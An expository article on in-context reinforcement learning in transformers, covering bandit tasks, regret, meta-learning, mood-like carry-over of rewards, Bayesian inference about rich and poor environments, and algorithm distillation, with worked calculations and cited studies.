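# In-context reinforcement learning in transformers, and whether reward history biases later behaviour

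## Learning from reward inside a context window

In-context reinforcement learning is a trained model's ability to get better at a task by using the rewards recorded in its input, while the model itself stays fixed. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, and it usually changes the learner. For example, a chess program that loses a game adjusts its internal numbers and plays a little differently next time. In the in-context version, the model's choices instead improve as the record of past actions and rewards grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work from 2023 and the behaviour itself to 2016.

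Most current research concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer can use a record of rewards to infer which option earns the most reward, but the record might also affect its behaviour in other ways. In people and other animals, a run of wins or losses also changes how boldly they act, sometimes in unrelated situations. Experiments can test whether anything similar happens in a transformer, but understanding those experiments requires some vocabulary from machine learning and a hypothesis from psychology.

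### Bandit tasks and regret

The simplest test of learning from reward is the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. On each turn, a player picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm gives rewards drawn from its own probability distribution, which the player can learn about only by pulling that arm.

Suppose a player chooses among three arms. Arm A gives one point with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.7, and otherwise they give nothing. The player tries each arm once, and only B gives a point, which has a 12% chance of happening. If the player then always chooses the arm with the best average so far, they will never pull C again. B's average falls each time it gives nothing but can never reach zero, while C's stays at zero because the player isn't pulling it.

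Taking the arm that currently looks best is exploitation. Choosing an arm in order to learn about it is exploration, and the player above needed more of it. But exploration has a price, since each test of A gives up half a point on average compared with C. The usual measure of how well a player strikes the balance is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm every time. In the form that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, use, regret after $T$ turns is

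$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ the average payout of the arm chosen on turn $t$. Over 100 turns the player who got stuck on B has a regret of 20.1: half a point for the single pull of A, and 0.2 for each of 98 pulls of B. Choosing at random would have cost 23.3 on average, so one unlucky pull of C has wiped out nearly all the benefit of paying attention. Luck on a given turn does not enter the formula. A point won from A still counts as a loss of 0.5, because A was the wrong arm to pull.

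A basic learner for this task keeps one estimate $Q$ per arm and corrects it after each pull:

$$Q_a \leftarrow Q_a + \alpha\,(r - Q_a)$$

The term in brackets, the reward received minus the reward expected, is the reward prediction error, and $\alpha$ sets how far a single result moves the estimate. A common choice rule picks each arm with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_a}$. When $\beta$ is large, the learner almost always picks the arm with the highest estimate, and when it is near zero, the choice is close to random. A run of luck could therefore have a lasting effect on either the estimate for the arm that produced it or $\beta$, which governs behaviour towards all the arms.

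### Weights and context

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which for a language model are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The important operation in each layer is attention, which brings information from earlier positions into each position. Each position $i$ has a query $q_i$, and each earlier position $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The layer adds to position $i$ a weighted average of the values, with weights proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. Positions whose keys best match the query get the most weight. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for each possible next token or action.

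In a bandit task, the sequence is the history of choices and rewards. Models built for decision making often receive one token per time step that stacks the last action, its reward and the current state, as Moeini and colleagues describe. A general language model can receive the same information as ordinary sentences. In both cases, when the model produces its choice for turn 20, attention can pick out the earlier turns when arm B was chosen and combine their rewards. The model loses this knowledge if the history is deleted.

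Two sets of numbers are at work here. The weights, which determine how the model makes its queries, keys and values, come out of training. The activations are the numbers it computes on the way from a particular input to an output, and they are different for every input. Conventional learning changes the weights: the model runs forward to an answer, an algorithm runs backward through the network to find how each weight contributed to the result, and the weights shift. In-context learning uses the forward run alone. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the model's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, as

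$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed at test time}$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ the current observation, $C_t$ the context (whatever text or data the model can read at that moment) and $\theta$ the weights. They add a condition: responding to a prompt does not count by itself, and the context has to carry evidence that changes later decisions in a direction relevant to the task. Moeini and colleagues look for a similar sign, performance that rises as task-related context accumulates.

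It is less certain how the network does this during the forward pass. One hypothesis is that the trained network carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm of its own. A more modest one, which Moeini and colleagues raise for the early systems, is that the network works out which of its training tasks the new one most resembles and behaves as it would there. The two can be hard to distinguish on familiar tasks, but they should produce different behaviour on tasks unlike those in training.

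If a frozen model shows a mood-like change in behaviour after a bad run, the change must come from the record of that run and the activations computed from it. A fresh context without that record is unaffected. Within a single context, though, an old record can remain after it stops being useful. Run and Ding study environments that change partway through, where rewards that were once good evidence become misleading and the model has to work out which parts of its history still apply.

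### Learning to learn

Meta-reinforcement learning offers the clearest explanation of why a network with frozen weights can learn. It trains an agent on many tasks so that the agent learns how to learn a new one from reward. Wang and colleagues did this with a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network takes in one step at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its memory.

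Each training episode began with a new task drawn at random and a reset hidden state. At every step the network received its previous action, the resulting reward, and any observation the task provided. Over thousands of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the total reward. Since the right action differed from one episode to the next, no fixed policy could do well. The weights that produced the most reward were those that made the hidden state track results and guide the next action accordingly. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and gave the network new tasks, which it learned through changes in its hidden state alone.

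One of their experiments adapts a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys in 1949. Harlow showed them two unfamiliar objects, one of them covering food. He repeated the same pair for several trials, shuffling the positions, and then introduced a new pair. Monkeys with enough practice needed only one trial with each new pair to choose correctly from then on. In the network's version, the objects were photographs on a simulated screen, and choosing one gained a point while choosing the other lost one. When tested on photographs it had not seen in training, the successful network chose the rewarded one from the second trial onward, whichever it had picked first. Even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level. The network's weights encoded the structure of the game, but they could not have encoded which photograph was rewarded, because that assignment was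 new in every episode. In the bandit tasks, performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the reward input.

A slow learning process sets the weights, and the weights make a second, faster learning process possible. The fast process can work differently from the slow one, and it reflects regularities in the tasks used for training. A transformer can also support this fast learning, and it does not have to compress the past into a fixed-size hidden state because it can use the whole record, up to the length of the context.

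### Mood as an estimate of the environment

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood is a running summary of whether recent outcomes have been better or worse than expected. Their example is an animal foraging among fruit trees. Sunshine or rain can increase the fruit on every tree at once, and an animal that updated its expectations one tree at a time would be slow to notice. If several pleasant surprises in a row improve its mood, and good mood makes the next fruit seem better than it is, its expectations will catch up with the change faster. Mood on this account follows the direction of change, so an orchard that had always been rich would not improve the animal's mood. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, point out that other models tie mood to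 the average level of reward. Both versions make mood an estimate of favourability, meaning either how much the environment offers across its options or whether that is rising or falling.

The relevant prediction is that outcomes from one source will bias expectations about others. Eldar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. When they later chose between the two sets, winners preferred the second and losers preferred the first, but only among participants who had reported being emotionally unstable.

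The finding that mood changes how people value later outcomes is not secure. In the two experiments of *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, a wheel of fortune changed people's mood as intended but had no significant effect on how often they chose the better option during the learning that followed. Carrillo and colleagues have also used simulated data to test how well researchers can recover the parameters of such mood models. The strength of mood's influence on how good an outcome seems was among the hardest to recover, with a correlation below 0.40 between true and recovered values at a realistic level of noise. The theory's other claim, that outcomes affect mood, is well supported but would matter less for a machine.

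### Three grades of effect

Past rewards can change later behaviour more or less widely, and it helps to have a name for each case.

Option-specific learning changes the estimated value of only the option that produced the outcome. If arm B gives a reward, the estimate for B rises and the player chooses B more often, while the estimates for A and C stay the same. The player now explores less, but only because B has the highest estimate. A careless observer could mistake this for a general change in attitude.

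A task-wide shift is a change in exploration or risk taking across a whole task, beyond what the separate option values explain. Wittmann, Fouragnan and colleagues (2020), in *Global reward state affects learning and activity in raphe nucleus*, found such a shift in four macaques that chose between pictures for drops of juice. Each session used three pictures but offered only two at a time, which let the researchers separate a picture's own record from the general supply of juice. Whether a monkey chose the same picture again when it next appeared depended on how much juice that picture had given and on a tendency to repeat choices, but the recent supply of juice from any source had an additional effect. When juice had been scarce, the monkeys were quicker to switch away from a picture, even one that had recently given juice. A learning model that included the general supply outperformed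 the best model without it in 47 of 65 sessions. In simulations, the same mechanism also made the learner wrongly credit a reward to choices made after the reward had arrived.

Cross-task spillover occurs when outcomes in one task affect responses to an unrelated one. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018), in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, alternated a general-knowledge quiz with offers of a physical challenge, squeezing a handgrip to just the right force for a chance of winning or losing money. They secretly varied the quiz's difficulty to create good and bad spells, and told participants that the two tasks were independent. Mood ratings rose and fell with the quiz results. Among the 23 people who gave ratings, better mood went with accepting more challenges than the stakes and difficulty could account for (a modest effect, p = 0.028).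 Participants' stated confidence about the handgrip did not follow their quiz results, which is evidence against the explanation that a good quiz round made them think they were skilled in general. A later study with electrodes inside the brains of 30 people, *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state*, used a similar pair of tasks and linked brain activity typical of good mood to heavier weighting of possible gains.

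For a language model, the counterpart would be giving more cautious answers to an unrelated question, such as one about tax or cooking, after a run of losses on a bandit task in the same context. Researchers would need to be careful to rule out more ordinary causes, such as the model continuing the tone of the earlier text.

Only a task-wide shift or a spillover into other tasks would resemble a mood. Option-specific learning, however strong, is only knowledge of which arm gives the most reward. The resemblance to a mood would be functional. An internal state could have a positive or negative character, or valence, in the sense that it follows good and bad outcomes and pushes behaviour one way or the other. This leaves open whether being in that state feels like anything.

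Engineers have built such states by hand. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers on artificial agents with emotions. In several of these papers, the agent's valence is computed by comparing its short-term average reward with its long-term average. In one design, valence acts directly on $\beta$, so how much the agent explores depends on how its recent reward compares with its long-term average. A standard transformer has no such built-in variable. If its exploration or caution does change with its luck, it must have learned the mechanism in training. Whether it would learn one depends a good deal on how often good luck in one situation predicted good luck in another in the tasks or text it was trained on.

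## When past rewards should change expectations about untried options

Someone who has eaten several excellent dishes at a restaurant has good reason to expect a dish they haven't tried to be excellent too. Gershman and Niv (2015) give this example in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, where they ask what value a learner should give an option it has never tried. They answer that it depends on how the options are related. If one kitchen makes every dish, a good dish is evidence about the rest of the menu, but much weaker evidence about the restaurant next door.

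A learner that raises its expectations of every option after a few rewards may be reasoning well. Its behaviour could look much like a good mood, so it helps to work out how large an increase the evidence justifies.

### Rich and poor environments

Suppose a two-armed bandit task comes in two equally common kinds. In a rich task, each arm's success rate comes from a Beta(8,2) distribution, which averages 0.8. In a poor task, the rates come from Beta(2,8), which averages 0.2. The player doesn't know which kind they are facing, so before the first pull, the best estimate of either arm's success rate is 0.50.

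The player pulls arm A four times and wins every time. Beta distributions are easy to update: a success adds one to the first number, a failure adds one to the second, and the average is the first number divided by the sum of both. In a rich task the first success therefore has probability 8/10, and the next three, each given the ones before, have probabilities 9/11, 10/12 and 11/13. In a poor task the four probabilities are 2/10, 3/11, 4/12 and 5/13. The denominators are the same, so they cancel in the comparison:

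$$\frac{P(\text{four successes} \mid \text{rich})}{P(\text{four successes} \mid \text{poor})} = \frac{8 \cdot 9 \cdot 10 \cdot 11}{2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 \cdot 5} = 66$$

With equal prior odds, the probability that the task is rich is now 66/67, or 98.5%. The estimate for arm B, which the player has never touched, becomes

$$0.985 \times 0.8 + 0.015 \times 0.2 = 0.79$$

Arm A's estimate is a little higher because its own successes count as well. It is 12/14 if the task is rich and 6/14 if it is poor, which gives 0.85 overall. Most of B's rise comes early, with one success on A lifting B's estimate to 0.68 and a second lifting it to 0.75.

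Now suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each arm is rich or poor. The four successes still put A at 0.85, but they give no information about B, which stays at 0.50. Four failures would mirror both results around 0.50, which here puts A at 0.15 and leaves B at 0.50.

| After four pulls of A | Estimate for A | Estimate for B, shared type | Gap | Estimate for B, separate types | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
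| Four successes | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Four failures | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The gap matters because it is the average reward a player gives up by exploring. After four wins, one pull of B loses the player 0.06 of a point on average if the arms share a type, and 0.35 if they don't. B is also more likely to be the better arm when the type is shared, with a probability of about 35% instead of 18%. A player who knows that the arms share a type should therefore be more willing to try B after a run of wins. After four failures, B is the better bet in both cases, but by a much smaller margin when the type is shared. If switching arms carried a penalty of a tenth of a point and only one pull remained, the player should switch when the types are separate and stay with A when they are shared.

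A learner that explores B freely after a run of wins on A may just have a better estimate of B than the experimenter does. An experimenter who assumes independent arms will calculate a value of 0.50 for B whatever happens on A. The learner will then seem to be acting on something other than its estimates, and the experimenter may record a task-wide shift.

Gershman and Niv's model is a more general version of this calculation. It has a parameter $b$ for the average success rate in the environment and a parameter $\rho$ for how tightly the arms cluster around that average. If arm $i$ has given $R_i$ successes in $C_i$ pulls, then for a known $b$ its estimated success rate is

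$$\frac{R_i + \rho b}{C_i + \rho}$$

and the learner averages this over its beliefs about $b$. The rich and poor tasks above are the case where $\rho$ is 10 and $b$ is either 0.8 or 0.2. The environment then carries as much weight as ten pulls of the arm itself. It settles the estimate for an untried arm completely, but after 90 pulls even a complete change of mind, from certainty that the task is poor to certainty that it is rich, should move the estimate by only 0.06. Justified carry-over is thus strongest for new options and fades with familiarity. A learner whose view of a well-known arm swings with the fortunes of other arms is doing something else.

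Some animal behaviour that looks emotional fits this account. Gershman and Niv cite many studies in which animals that had received electric shocks were slower to approach unfamiliar objects, and suggest that the animals had inferred that the environment contained unpleasant things. Laboratory rats are also more drawn to novelty than wild rats, which have more to fear. A fearful mood could also produce both behaviours. But the paper's two behavioural experiments, which tested the model's predictions in people, support the idea that humans learn how options are related and use this to predict the value of new ones.

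### Adding the same amount to every option

It is tempting to picture good mood as a lift in the estimated value of everything. Under the standard choice rule, where each arm's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta Q_a}$, such a lift would do nothing. If a run of luck adds the same amount $c$ to every estimate, then

$$\frac{e^{\beta (Q_a + c)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta (Q_k + c)}} = \frac{e^{\beta c}\, e^{\beta Q_a}}{e^{\beta c} \sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}} = \frac{e^{\beta Q_a}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}}$$

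and $c$ has disappeared. A player who expects 0.9 from one arm and 0.8 from the other chooses exactly as they would if they expected 0.3 and 0.2. The inference about rich and poor tasks did change behaviour, but only because it raised B while A stayed where its own record had put it.

Shared terms of this kind also appear in optimal play. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* models a three-armed task in which new options occasionally replace old ones. When one option gives a reward several times in a row, its value rises. The future value of choosing any of the three also rises, because the player can expect more reward overall. Any part of this increase in future value that is the same for all three options does not affect which one to pick.

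An equal increase in the expected value of every option cancels out when the learner compares them. It can change behaviour only if it also affects how random the learner's choices are, a bonus for exploring, the appeal of an outside option or the learner's attitude to risk. Mood, as Eldar and colleagues describe it, does not cancel out in this way, because it inflates each reward as it arrives and so favours whichever option the learner is choosing at the time.

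Randomness is the simplest of these. With $\beta$ at 5 and the gap of 0.06 from the shared case, the learner picks A 57% of the time. If $\beta$ rises to 20, it picks A 77% of the time, although neither estimate has changed. An exploration bonus is an amount added to the estimated value of options the learner knows little about. It affects choices because it is larger for unfamiliar arms and shrinks as they become familiar. If a favourable environment made the bonus larger, the learner would explore more after good fortune even if it did not rate any particular arm more highly.

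Suppose the player has an outside option, which is to leave the task for a sure 0.6 points per turn. Raising the expected reward of the arms alone can then change whether they should play at all. They should stay if the task is probably rich and leave if it is probably poor. Animals face a similar choice when they feed in a patch that is running out. Under the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, they should leave when the patch's yield falls below the average yield of the environment, including travelling time. Here a rich environment has the opposite effect and makes it worth leaving the current patch sooner, because there is more to gain elsewhere.

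Artificial agents can learn to behave this way. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 recurrent agents in a simulated world with two patches. The reward from a patch decayed while the agent stayed in it, and entering one patch restored the other. The distance between the patches varied between episodes, and longer distances made an episode effectively poorer. The agents stayed in a patch 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre of distance. They overstayed the theorem's optimum by 15.8 steps on average, but training had taught them to value immediate rewards more than later ones. Once the researchers accounted for this, the discrepancy was 0.9 steps, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

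In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) attribute good patch-leaving to an agent's ability to predict what will happen next. Their agent with a learned model of its world followed the marginal value theorem more closely than agents without one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained also left patches well, without an explicit model of this kind.

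The macaques in Wittmann and colleagues' experiment did the opposite of what the theorem recommends, giving up on a picture sooner when juice was generally scarce. Their behaviour makes more sense if the general supply of juice affected how much they valued the picture they had just chosen. A favourable environment can therefore make a learner persist longer or give up sooner, depending on whether it raises the learner's estimate of the current option or of the alternatives.

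Attitude to risk can matter when the same amount is added to every outcome, because the amount may be added before the learner works out what an outcome is worth to it. Suppose a learner values points by their square root. If it can have a sure 4 points or an even chance of 0 or 9, it takes the sure 4, because that is worth 2 to it and the gamble is worth 1.5. If every outcome is raised by 16 points, it gambles, because the sure option is now worth about 4.47 and the gamble 4.5. A learner that cares only about average points would gamble both times.

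According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), ordinary meta-training leads towards that second kind of learner. The paper's agents became sensitive to risk only after a change in the training procedure. A change in risk taking after wins would therefore need another explanation in an agent with only ordinary training.

### Carry-over depends on the training tasks

A network that learns to learn has to learn during training how a bandit's arms are related. Wang and colleagues tested whether recurrent agents do this. They trained one set of agents on two-armed bandits whose success rates were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, they measured regret on new tasks.

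The trained agents were compared with three established methods. UCB adds a bonus to arms it has seldom tried. Thompson sampling, which some transformers also learn to approximate, draws one plausible set of success rates and plays the best arm under it. Gittins indices give the optimal strategy for independent arms. The agents had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than Gittins indices. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show what the training method can achieve when it works well.

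In the linked version, one arm's success rate was always one minus the other's, so a success on A should lower the estimate for B. In the medium-difficulty tasks, where the rates were 0.25 and 0.75, four successes on A should lower the estimate for B from 0.50 to 0.26. In the rich and poor tasks, the same four successes raised it to 0.79.

On linked tasks, agents trained on linked arms did about as well as Gittins indices and better than agents trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms, where the relationship they had learned to rely on no longer existed. Agents trained on easy or medium tasks coped well when the success rate could take any value, but those trained only on hard tasks, with rates of 0.4 and 0.6, adapted poorly to easier ones.

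Monkeys can also learn this kind of opposite link. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018) discusses an experiment in which one of two targets gave juice and the other didn't, and the two occasionally switched. As soon as a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other changed too, before the monkey had any new experience with that other target.

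A low reward from one arm can also raise the expected reward of a particular untried arm. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, nine of eleven arms paid 1 point, one paid 5, and the last paid a small amount that identified the 5-point arm. A payout of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. The agent learned to begin with the informative arm, although that arm's average payout was 0.55 and a random choice among the other ten would have averaged 1.4.

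These experiments are good evidence that the direction of carry-over is learned, but none of their training tasks favoured the mood-like direction, in which a win on one arm raises expectations for the others. When the arms' success rates are linked, they always add up to one, so the average rate is the same in every task. When the rates are independent, some tasks have a higher average than others, but results from one arm don't help predict the success rate of an untried one. A network would need training on something like the rich and poor tasks before we could expect a win on one arm to raise its expectations for the others.

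### Looking for favourability in the hidden state

If a recurrent agent tracked favourability, it would have to store the estimate in the hidden state that serves as its memory. Researchers have tried to find out what that state contains, mostly by comparing it with an ideal learner's beliefs.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested indirectly whether an agent's memory serves as a belief about which task it is in. In their simplest setting, one of two arms always gave a reward and the other never did, so there were two possible tasks. They trained a normal agent and a second agent whose memory they wiped after every pull. From the second pull onwards, they gave the second agent a signal identifying the task. Both agents averaged 9.5 points out of 10, the highest expected score without knowing in advance which arm gives the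 reward. Alver and Precup conclude that the normal agent's memory does serve as such a belief. The result is consistent with that, but a memory that stored only whether to repeat the last action or switch would have done just as well. The two tasks also offered equal rewards, so there was no difference in favourability for the agent to remember.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares trained networks with optimal agents more directly. A Bayes-optimal agent earns as much reward on average as the evidence allows, given the range of tasks it might face. On a bandit with independent arms that win or lose, it only has to remember the number of successes and failures on each arm. Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on four bandit tasks and ten prediction tasks, and found their behaviour almost indistinguishable from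 optimal. They then trained small translator networks to convert a trained agent's hidden state into the optimal agent's counts, and vice versa.

Hidden states translated well into counts, and the converted states led to nearly the same performance. Translating counts into hidden states was less accurate, probably because the hidden states also contained unnecessary information, such as the order of the results. However, the hidden states of untrained networks often translated into counts about as well. A random recurrent network tends to give every history its own distinct state, and a flexible translator can recover almost anything from those states. Recovering a quantity from a network's hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

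In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a wider set of tasks. Standard agents earned close to the optimal reward on most tasks without forming a compact version of the optimal beliefs. Agents that also had to predict their next observation and reward came closer to forming one. Only these predictive agents mastered a task like the one with the informative eleventh arm. The standard agents learned to pull that arm but didn't consistently use the information it gave, although Wang and colleagues' agent did when it received the rewards in a more convenient format. In both Mikulik and colleagues' bandits and Kuo and colleagues' two-armed ones, each arm's rewards were independent of the other's, so an ideal learner would not have needed a shared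 estimate of favourability.

Recurrent agents can track a property of the whole task when it helps them. Wang and Kurth-Nelson simulated a bandit whose success rates held steady in some periods and fluctuated in others. The network learned faster when the rates fluctuated, as people do, and 37% of its units tracked how changeable the environment was. But the two success rates always added up to one, so their average never changed, and the units could not have been tracking how generous the task was.

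The foraging agents show the closest thing to an internal trace of how favourable an environment is. In one agent, Wispinski and colleagues measured how much the activity of an example unit rose between the agent entering a patch and leaving it. The rise was larger when patches were farther apart. The same was true of a broader activity pattern that accounted for about 14% of the variation in the recurrent layer. The researchers compare this to a threshold for leaving that depends on the environment's average reward. However, the agent could sense the distance to objects in every direction, so it may have been responding to the length of the journey rather than to past rewards.

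No published study appears to have decoded average reward or richness from the hidden state of a meta-trained agent. Such a signal may well exist, because many of these agents are trained to estimate their future reward. But a single excellent arm can make that estimate high even when all the others are terrible.

Decoding alone would not settle the matter either. The successes and failures on each arm are enough to calculate how rewarding a task has been, so a decoder could recover this richness from a network that keeps only separate counts and never combines them. A better test would train one network on tasks where the arms share a type and another on tasks where they don't, then give both the same reward history. If the first network combines the counts, raising its internal estimate of richness should make it more likely to choose an untried arm, while a matching increase in the second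 network should not.

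## Algorithm distillation: imitating a learner's whole history

Wang and colleagues' recurrent agents became good learners because their training raised the total reward they collected. A transformer can also become a good learner without collecting any reward during training. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. The transformer reads records of another learner's progress and is trained only to predict what that learner did next. It can therefore learn how to respond to wins and losses by copying that learner's reactions.

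### From learning histories to a frozen model

The procedure starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source. Laskin and colleagues ran it from scratch on many separate tasks and saved every observation, action and reward. In their Dark Room task, for example, an agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find a hidden goal cell. It observes only its own coordinates and whether it has just received a point. A learning history for one goal begins with many episodes of wandering and ends with many in which the agent walks directly to the goal.

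They then trained a transformer to predict the source's actions from the record so far. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where $n$ numbers the learning histories, $h_{t-1}$ is the record up to the previous step, $o_t$ is the current observation and $a_t$ is the action the source took. If the model gave that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds 0.11 to the loss, and if it gave it 0.5, the step adds 0.69. Rewards appear only inside the record. The loss is the same whether the source's action was brilliant or foolish, so the model gains nothing in training by choosing better than the source did.

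Full histories are too long for a transformer to process at once, so Laskin and colleagues trained on segments that each covered several episodes. To test the model, they froze its weights and gave it a new task and an empty context. The context then filled with the model's own actions and rewards, and the oldest steps dropped out once it was full.

### Why imitation leads to improvement

Suppose the context holds three episodes of Dark Room. The source misses the goal in the first, happens to reach it at step 15 in the second, and reaches it at step 11 in the third. It will probably do slightly better in the fourth. A model that just continues the third episode's behaviour will make systematic prediction errors, so training will push it towards predicting a slightly better policy than the one in its context. At test time the model acts on its predictions, which adds a slightly better episode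 to the context, and its next predictions improve on that episode in turn.

This works only if the context is long enough to show the source improving. Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of learning when the context was about one episode long, but near-optimal results required a context of two to four episodes.

The improvement must also be large enough to notice. In one experiment, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of each history, reducing 2,000 episodes to 200, and the distilled model learned much faster than the source algorithm. However, in-context learning becomes unstable when too many episodes are missing, according to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which replaces the transformer with a different kind of sequence model.

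Expert records lack this progression. An expert in Dark Room walks straight to the goal because earlier training put the location into its weights. A model that imitates experts sees direct walks to many different places but never a search, so it has no example to follow when it has to explore for a new goal. Laskin and colleagues tested this with a model that had the same design and the same context spanning several episodes but saw only expert data, so they could attribute the difference in results to the learning progress in the data. Expert knowledge can still help if each exploratory record is labelled with the best action, which is how decision-pretrained transformers learn.

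### Results and failures

| Environment | Task | Algorithm distillation | Imitating experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Find the best of 10 arms in 100 pulls | Learns, including on unfamiliar tasks | Better than chance on familiar tasks, but doesn't learn reliably |
| Dark Room | Find an unseen goal on a 9 × 9 grid | Learns | Flat or declining |
| Dark Room (Hard) | The same on a 17 × 17 grid, with a single point for reaching the goal | Learns | Flat or declining |
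| Dark Key-to-Door | Find an unseen key, then an unseen door | Near-optimal, mostly on new tasks | Slight improvement |
| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform in a 3D maze from images | Learns | Flat or declining |

The slight improvement in Key-to-Door occurs because the agent starts each episode in a random place, which is sometimes next to the key.

Laskin and colleagues also compared their model with RL², a recurrent agent trained directly for reward, much like Wang and colleagues' agents. They trained RL² for a billion steps and treated its final score as a rough upper bound. The distilled model matched that score in the grid worlds and came within 13% of it in the maze.

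The distilled model needed less experience than its source to learn a new task, although the source reached a slightly higher final score. The model learned faster partly because, in the grid worlds, the source pooled the experience of 100 copies acting in parallel, and Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately. In each history, the agent therefore improves much faster than its own experience could explain, and the transformer learns to improve at that rate.

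The method needs variety in its training tasks. Key-to-Door has 6,561 possible combinations of key and door. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 of them showed no in-context learning on new ones, and models trained on 37 to 151 learned a little. The best models were trained on 1,212 or 2,424. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability on actions the source didn't take, also improved results on the hard version of Dark Room. The method is difficult to use when episodes last thousands of steps, because the context has to hold several episodes.

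### What the model copies

With enough data, a distilled model should respond to wins and losses as its source would. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive the policy that minimises the loss:

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, P_\phi(a \mid x, M)$$

Here $x$ is the record so far, $M$ is a possible task and $\phi$ is the source. The model averages the source's action probabilities at that point over the tasks that could have produced the record, weighting each task by how likely it is given the record. Ma and colleagues call this posterior sampling, but that term usually means drawing a task and acting optimally for it, whereas this policy reproduces the source's behaviour, including its mistakes.

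The formula becomes simpler when the source is a bandit algorithm such as UCB and the context holds the complete record. UCB doesn't know which task it is in either. Its choice depends only on the record, so $P_\phi(a \mid x, M)$ is the same for every task and the sum reduces to UCB's own rule. In the version that Ma and colleagues used, UCB pulls each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest

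$$\hat\mu_a + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $N_a$ is the number of times UCB has pulled it. If arm A always pays 0.8 and arm B always pays 0.6, the next five pulls are A, B, A, A, B. If both arms paid half a point less, the order would be the same, since an equal change to every arm cancels out here too. A generally generous task therefore doesn't make UCB bolder. A perfect copy of UCB would have no mood.

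It would also ignore evidence that a better learner would use. In the earlier example of rich and poor tasks, four wins on arm A should raise the estimate for an untried arm B from 0.50 to 0.79. UCB doesn't make this inference because it keeps a separate average for each arm. A model distilled from it should not make the inference either, even if every training task was either rich or poor. Any carry-over between arms should therefore come from the source algorithm, rather than from the training tasks as it did in Wang and colleagues' agents.

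An experiment by Laskin and colleagues supports this. In 95% of their training bandits, odd-numbered arms were more likely to give the reward, and in testing they reversed the pattern. The model distilled from UCB did nearly as well as UCB itself on the reversed tasks, while RL², which had learned from reward, did not adapt. UCB has no built-in preference for odd-numbered arms, and the model distilled from it seems to have learned little preference for them from the training tasks.

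That reasoning assumes a complete record. When old steps have dropped out of the context, the model must infer what they contained, and its knowledge of the training tasks becomes useful again. Suppose all the pulls of B are missing. If each training task was either rich or poor, wins on A make it more likely that B also did well, and therefore that UCB would now return to B. Losing old steps could therefore produce the carry-over that the source algorithm lacks. Neither Laskin and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested this prediction.

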